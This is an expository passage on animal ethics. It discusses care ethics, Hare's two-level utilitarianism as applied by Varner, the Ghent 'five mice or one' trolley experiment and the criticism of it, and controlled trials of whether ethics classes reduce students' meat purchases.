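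In *Animal Crisis* (2022), Crary and Gruen look at particular animals, such as orangutans whose forests people have cleared for palm oil, and ask which institutions put them in danger. They argue that the same economic systems often harm animals and poor people, and that moral philosophers overlook this when they take a set of options as given. On this view, the important fact about the barn fire is that an industry finds it profitable to lock up thousands of pigs in a building that nobody can evacuate, not how many pigs equal one farm worker.

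That is a good reason to look for other options before deciding between two bad ones. It doesn't help the firefighter, who has to open a door tonight, and it only partly helps reformers, who still have to decide which of many harmful institutions to try to change first, such as palm oil or pig farming.

Care is also hard to extend to strangers. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compared empathy to a spotlight, because it picks out a few individuals and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel more for a calf with a name than for a tank of fish. Gruen can answer that her kind of empathy includes reflection, which lets us notice and correct this bias. But to know how far to correct it, we need some idea of how much the fish matter compared with the calf, and we can't get that by attending closely to the calf.

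Relationships can settle some of these cases. A dairy farmer has a responsibility to her own cows that she doesn't have to somebody else's fish, so she may look after the cows first without comparing the two. A donor with no connection to either can't decide this way. She could attend carefully to one fish and then remind herself that there are a million like it, but the second step is aggregation.

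### Two levels of moral thinking

A utilitarian can agree with much of this. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people need two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple principles, absorbed so deeply that breaking them feels wrong. At the critical level, they work out which act, or which set of principles, would be best for everyone affected. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could use critical thinking all the time. He thought human beings were too slow, ignorant and partial to themselves to do the same, so they should mostly rely on intuitive principles and use critical thinking mainly to choose those principles, resolve conflicts between them and deal with very unusual cases.

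Here is an invented case that shows why someone who cares only about totals might obey a rule that is sometimes wrong. European Union transport law generally treats an animal that can't walk unaided as unfit to travel. Suppose that drivers come across 1,000 such animals, and that 20 of them really would be better off if the drivers took them. Drivers who follow the rule make 20 mistakes. Drivers who use their own judgement might recognise ten of the 20 exceptions, but might also talk themselves into loading 49 of the other 980. They would make 59 mistakes in all. Let m be the badness of wrongly leaving an animal behind and w the badness of wrongly loading one. The rule does less harm if

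20m < 10m + 49w

so it is better unless m is more than 4.9 times w. The driver doesn't need to know any of this, although whoever wrote the rule should have had some idea of it.

Gary Varner applied Hare's theory to animals in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012). He counts laws and professional codes among the intuitive rules, along with everyday morality, so a vet or a laboratory technician works with more specific rules than other people do. He thinks the rules should distinguish between kinds of animals. Persons, in his sense, understand their lives as a story. Near-persons, which may include apes and elephants, can remember and anticipate but don't understand their lives this way, and other animals are merely sentient. Varner argues that good rules would give near-persons some of the special respect we give to persons, and might permit some forms of humane farming of merely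 sentient animals. Sebo's proposal to use different decision procedures for different groups of animals is similar, though he also means it to appeal to people who believe in rights.

Bernard Williams objected that people can't really keep the two levels of thinking apart. Someone who loves her dog doesn't regard her loyalty as a useful habit, and if she came to see it that way, the habit might weaken. Hare could reply, more convincingly for transport rules than for love, that people manage something like this separation often enough. A nurse, for example, can follow a hygiene rule without thinking about infection rates, feel bad when she forgets it and still help to revise it at the next staff meeting.

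Hare's theory also leaves most of the difficult comparisons to whoever chooses the rules. Varner has to decide how much protection a near-person should get, which depends partly on how much apes and chickens can gain or lose. People who follow the rules can avoid the calculation only because someone else has done it or guessed at the answer.

### Revising a rule

People can revise some rules without comparing different harms. If a rule protects animals that feel pain, and scientists find good evidence that octopuses feel pain, consistency is enough reason to extend the rule to octopuses. Virtue and care can also lead people to revise rules. A farm worker who is used to a painful procedure might pay close attention to one calf and realise that the procedure is callous, even though everyone calls it routine.

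Other revisions do involve weighing. Suppose a shelter has always refused to kill healthy dogs but is now so full that the dogs fight and fall ill. Its staff could keep the rule and turn new dogs away, or they could relax it. There are compassionate reasons for both options, so the staff need to consider how many dogs each policy would affect and what would happen to them, although they may also believe that killing is worse than failing to rescue. They can do this weighing once, at a meeting, instead of every time a dog arrives.

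Psychologists have found that people adjust their approach to moral decisions when they see how their decisions turn out. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports experiments in which participants faced 13 realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favored one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits favored the other. One dilemma was whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals. Participants learned the outcome of each choice before making the next one, and they came to rely more on whichever approach had worked better. The experiments don't show which rules are good, because the researchers decided which choices would end well.

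### Five mice or one

All these arguments make assumptions about how people behave when a choice is real. A few psychologists have tested this, and one well-known experiment used animals. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) invited students at Ghent University in Belgium into a laboratory one at a time. Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered any shocks.

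One or two weeks earlier, the same students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice the few for the many in ten hypothetical dilemmas, mostly about human victims. The scale ran from 1 (absolutely inappropriate) to 5 (absolutely appropriate). A second group of students rated the same dilemmas and then only imagined the choice about the mice.

| | Mice in the room | Imagined mice |
|---|---:|---:|
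| Students | 192 | 83 |
| Sent the shock to the single mouse | 84% | 66% |
| Odds of doing so, for each extra point on the ten dilemmas | × 1.35 (p = 0.41) | × 2.14 (p = 0.03) |

Students were about half as likely to let the five mice be shocked when the mice were in front of them as when the mice were imaginary. Their earlier ratings predicted their choices about imaginary mice but didn't clearly predict their choices about real ones. Taken at face value, the odds in the last row imply that one extra point would raise the share who diverted the shock from 66% to about 81% in the imaginary case, but only from 84% to 88% in the laboratory.

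The ratings did predict how students felt about their decision in the laboratory. Those who approved more of sacrificing the few had less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner. Students with more empathy for animals felt more discomfort (r = 0.28) but were about as likely as the others to press the button.

On average, the students were 55% sure that the mice would get no shock, although only 12 were completely sure. Their doubt could have made it easier to press the button. But Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the most sceptical students, and the average discomfort was 5.34 out of 7, so most of them seem to have taken the possibility of a shock seriously.

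### The critics and later experiments

Four groups of researchers published criticisms in 2019. The most damaging came from Evans and Brandt (2019), who noticed that the original analysis never compared the two odds ratios. A clear link in one group and an unclear link in the other don't prove that the links differ. Evans and Brandt tested the difference and found that it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.32). But the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the test couldn't rule one out.

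Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted that their experiment was too small to settle this. But they argued that the group with mice in the room was large enough on its own to give a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imagined mice. On their analysis, the data favoured a stronger link with hypothetical choices over no difference by only about 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence. The safest reading is that hypothetical answers probably don't predict real choices strongly, but may predict them a little.

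Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, thought the study missed the purpose of such dilemmas, which are most useful for comparing cases, such as finding out why people approve of hitting a switch but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge. According to *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people draw the same distinction in stories where the victims lose a job or some income instead of their lives, so it isn't just a reaction to outlandish cases. Plunkett and Greene also combined the students' ratings in a different way and found a borderline link with the choice about the mice in the laboratory. Bostyn and Roets replied that this measure discarded information and relied on assumptions that the data contradicted.

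Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) pointed out that few people face a trolley case, but many judge others who do. Hypothetical answers may help predict how the public will react to a wildlife manager who shoots owls, even if they don't predict what the manager will do. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed. The remaining critics, Colman, Gold and Pulford, objected to deceiving participants. They also noted that they had already run experiments with real consequences, in which people decided which children would lose donated meals.

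Later experiments found a somewhat stronger link between hypothetical answers and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, by Bostyn, Gouwy, De Craene and colleagues (2025), 794 people chose between letting two human volunteers receive a painful shock and directing it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. According to the paper, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

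In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) asked 301 people to decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. The same people had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier. Those who had always minimised deaths in their earlier answers were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses in every scenario. When he looked only at scenarios in which somebody was bound to lose money, the difference was 7 points and less certain. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse research, which Bostyn and others repeated in a 2025 study, as mixed. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, also describes the wider evidence as mixed.

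The experiments can't show whether the balance of harms is what makes an act right. If all 192 students had shocked the single mouse, they might all have been wrong. The experiments are more relevant to whether people should decide by weighing harms, but they don't give much support to critics of dilemmas, because people became more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when live mice were in the room. The harms were also unusually easy to compare, since the choice involved one species and identical shocks. The experiments therefore don't show how people weigh harms that differ in severity or fall on different species.

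A student could press the button without calculating anything. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) complain that psychologists label such choices "utilitarian" without checking how people reached them. An even split between acting and not acting could come from people guessing, or from people asking what a virtuous person would do. Kahane (2015) also argued, in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, that ordinary people who would sacrifice one to save several usually don't have a genuinely utilitarian outlook.

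The experiment with human volunteers revealed more about people's reasons. After watching the first shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. Some wanted to spread the pain fairly. Others said the pair at least had each other, or that they didn't want to be responsible for picking a victim. Someone who compared only the number of shocks would have had no reason to switch. But a person weighing the harms carefully could take some of these reasons into account, since pain may be easier to bear in company and a second shock may be worse than a first. A mouse or a hen might also suffer less beside a familiar companion, which is the kind of detail Gruen wants people to notice.

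### A class on eating meat

Practice in moral reasoning might still make people treat animals better, whether or not they calculate afterwards. Professional ethicists have had more of this practice than anyone, but their eating habits offer little support for the idea. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% of professors outside philosophy. These figures are self-reported, and ethicists may differ from other people in many ways besides their training.

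A controlled trial by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020), *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, gave a more hopeful result. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and spent 50 minutes in a group discussion. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate.

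Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had discussed meat and stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical.

A fall of seven percentage points is a large effect for one reading and one discussion. But the receipts covered only campus purchases by a minority of the students, who may have eaten more meat elsewhere. They also didn't measure how much animals benefited. A student who switched from beef to eggs would have counted as a success, although on the estimates discussed earlier she might have caused more suffering.

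The same researchers tried again with 730 students (2021) and got a similar result. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the class, and didn't change in a comparison group. Half of the students who took the class also watched footage from factory farms, which made no detectable difference. This is some evidence that the reading or the discussion was enough, though only 113 of these students supplied receipts, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the footage.

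Students in the meat classes read James Rachels's *The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism*, which they could accept without deciding how many chickens are worth one cow. The trials therefore suggest that moral argument can change how people treat animals, but they don't show that practice with trolley-style trade-offs would do the same. To test that, researchers would have to give one group Rachels's essay and another group a trolley problem about cows, then compare the meals each group bought.
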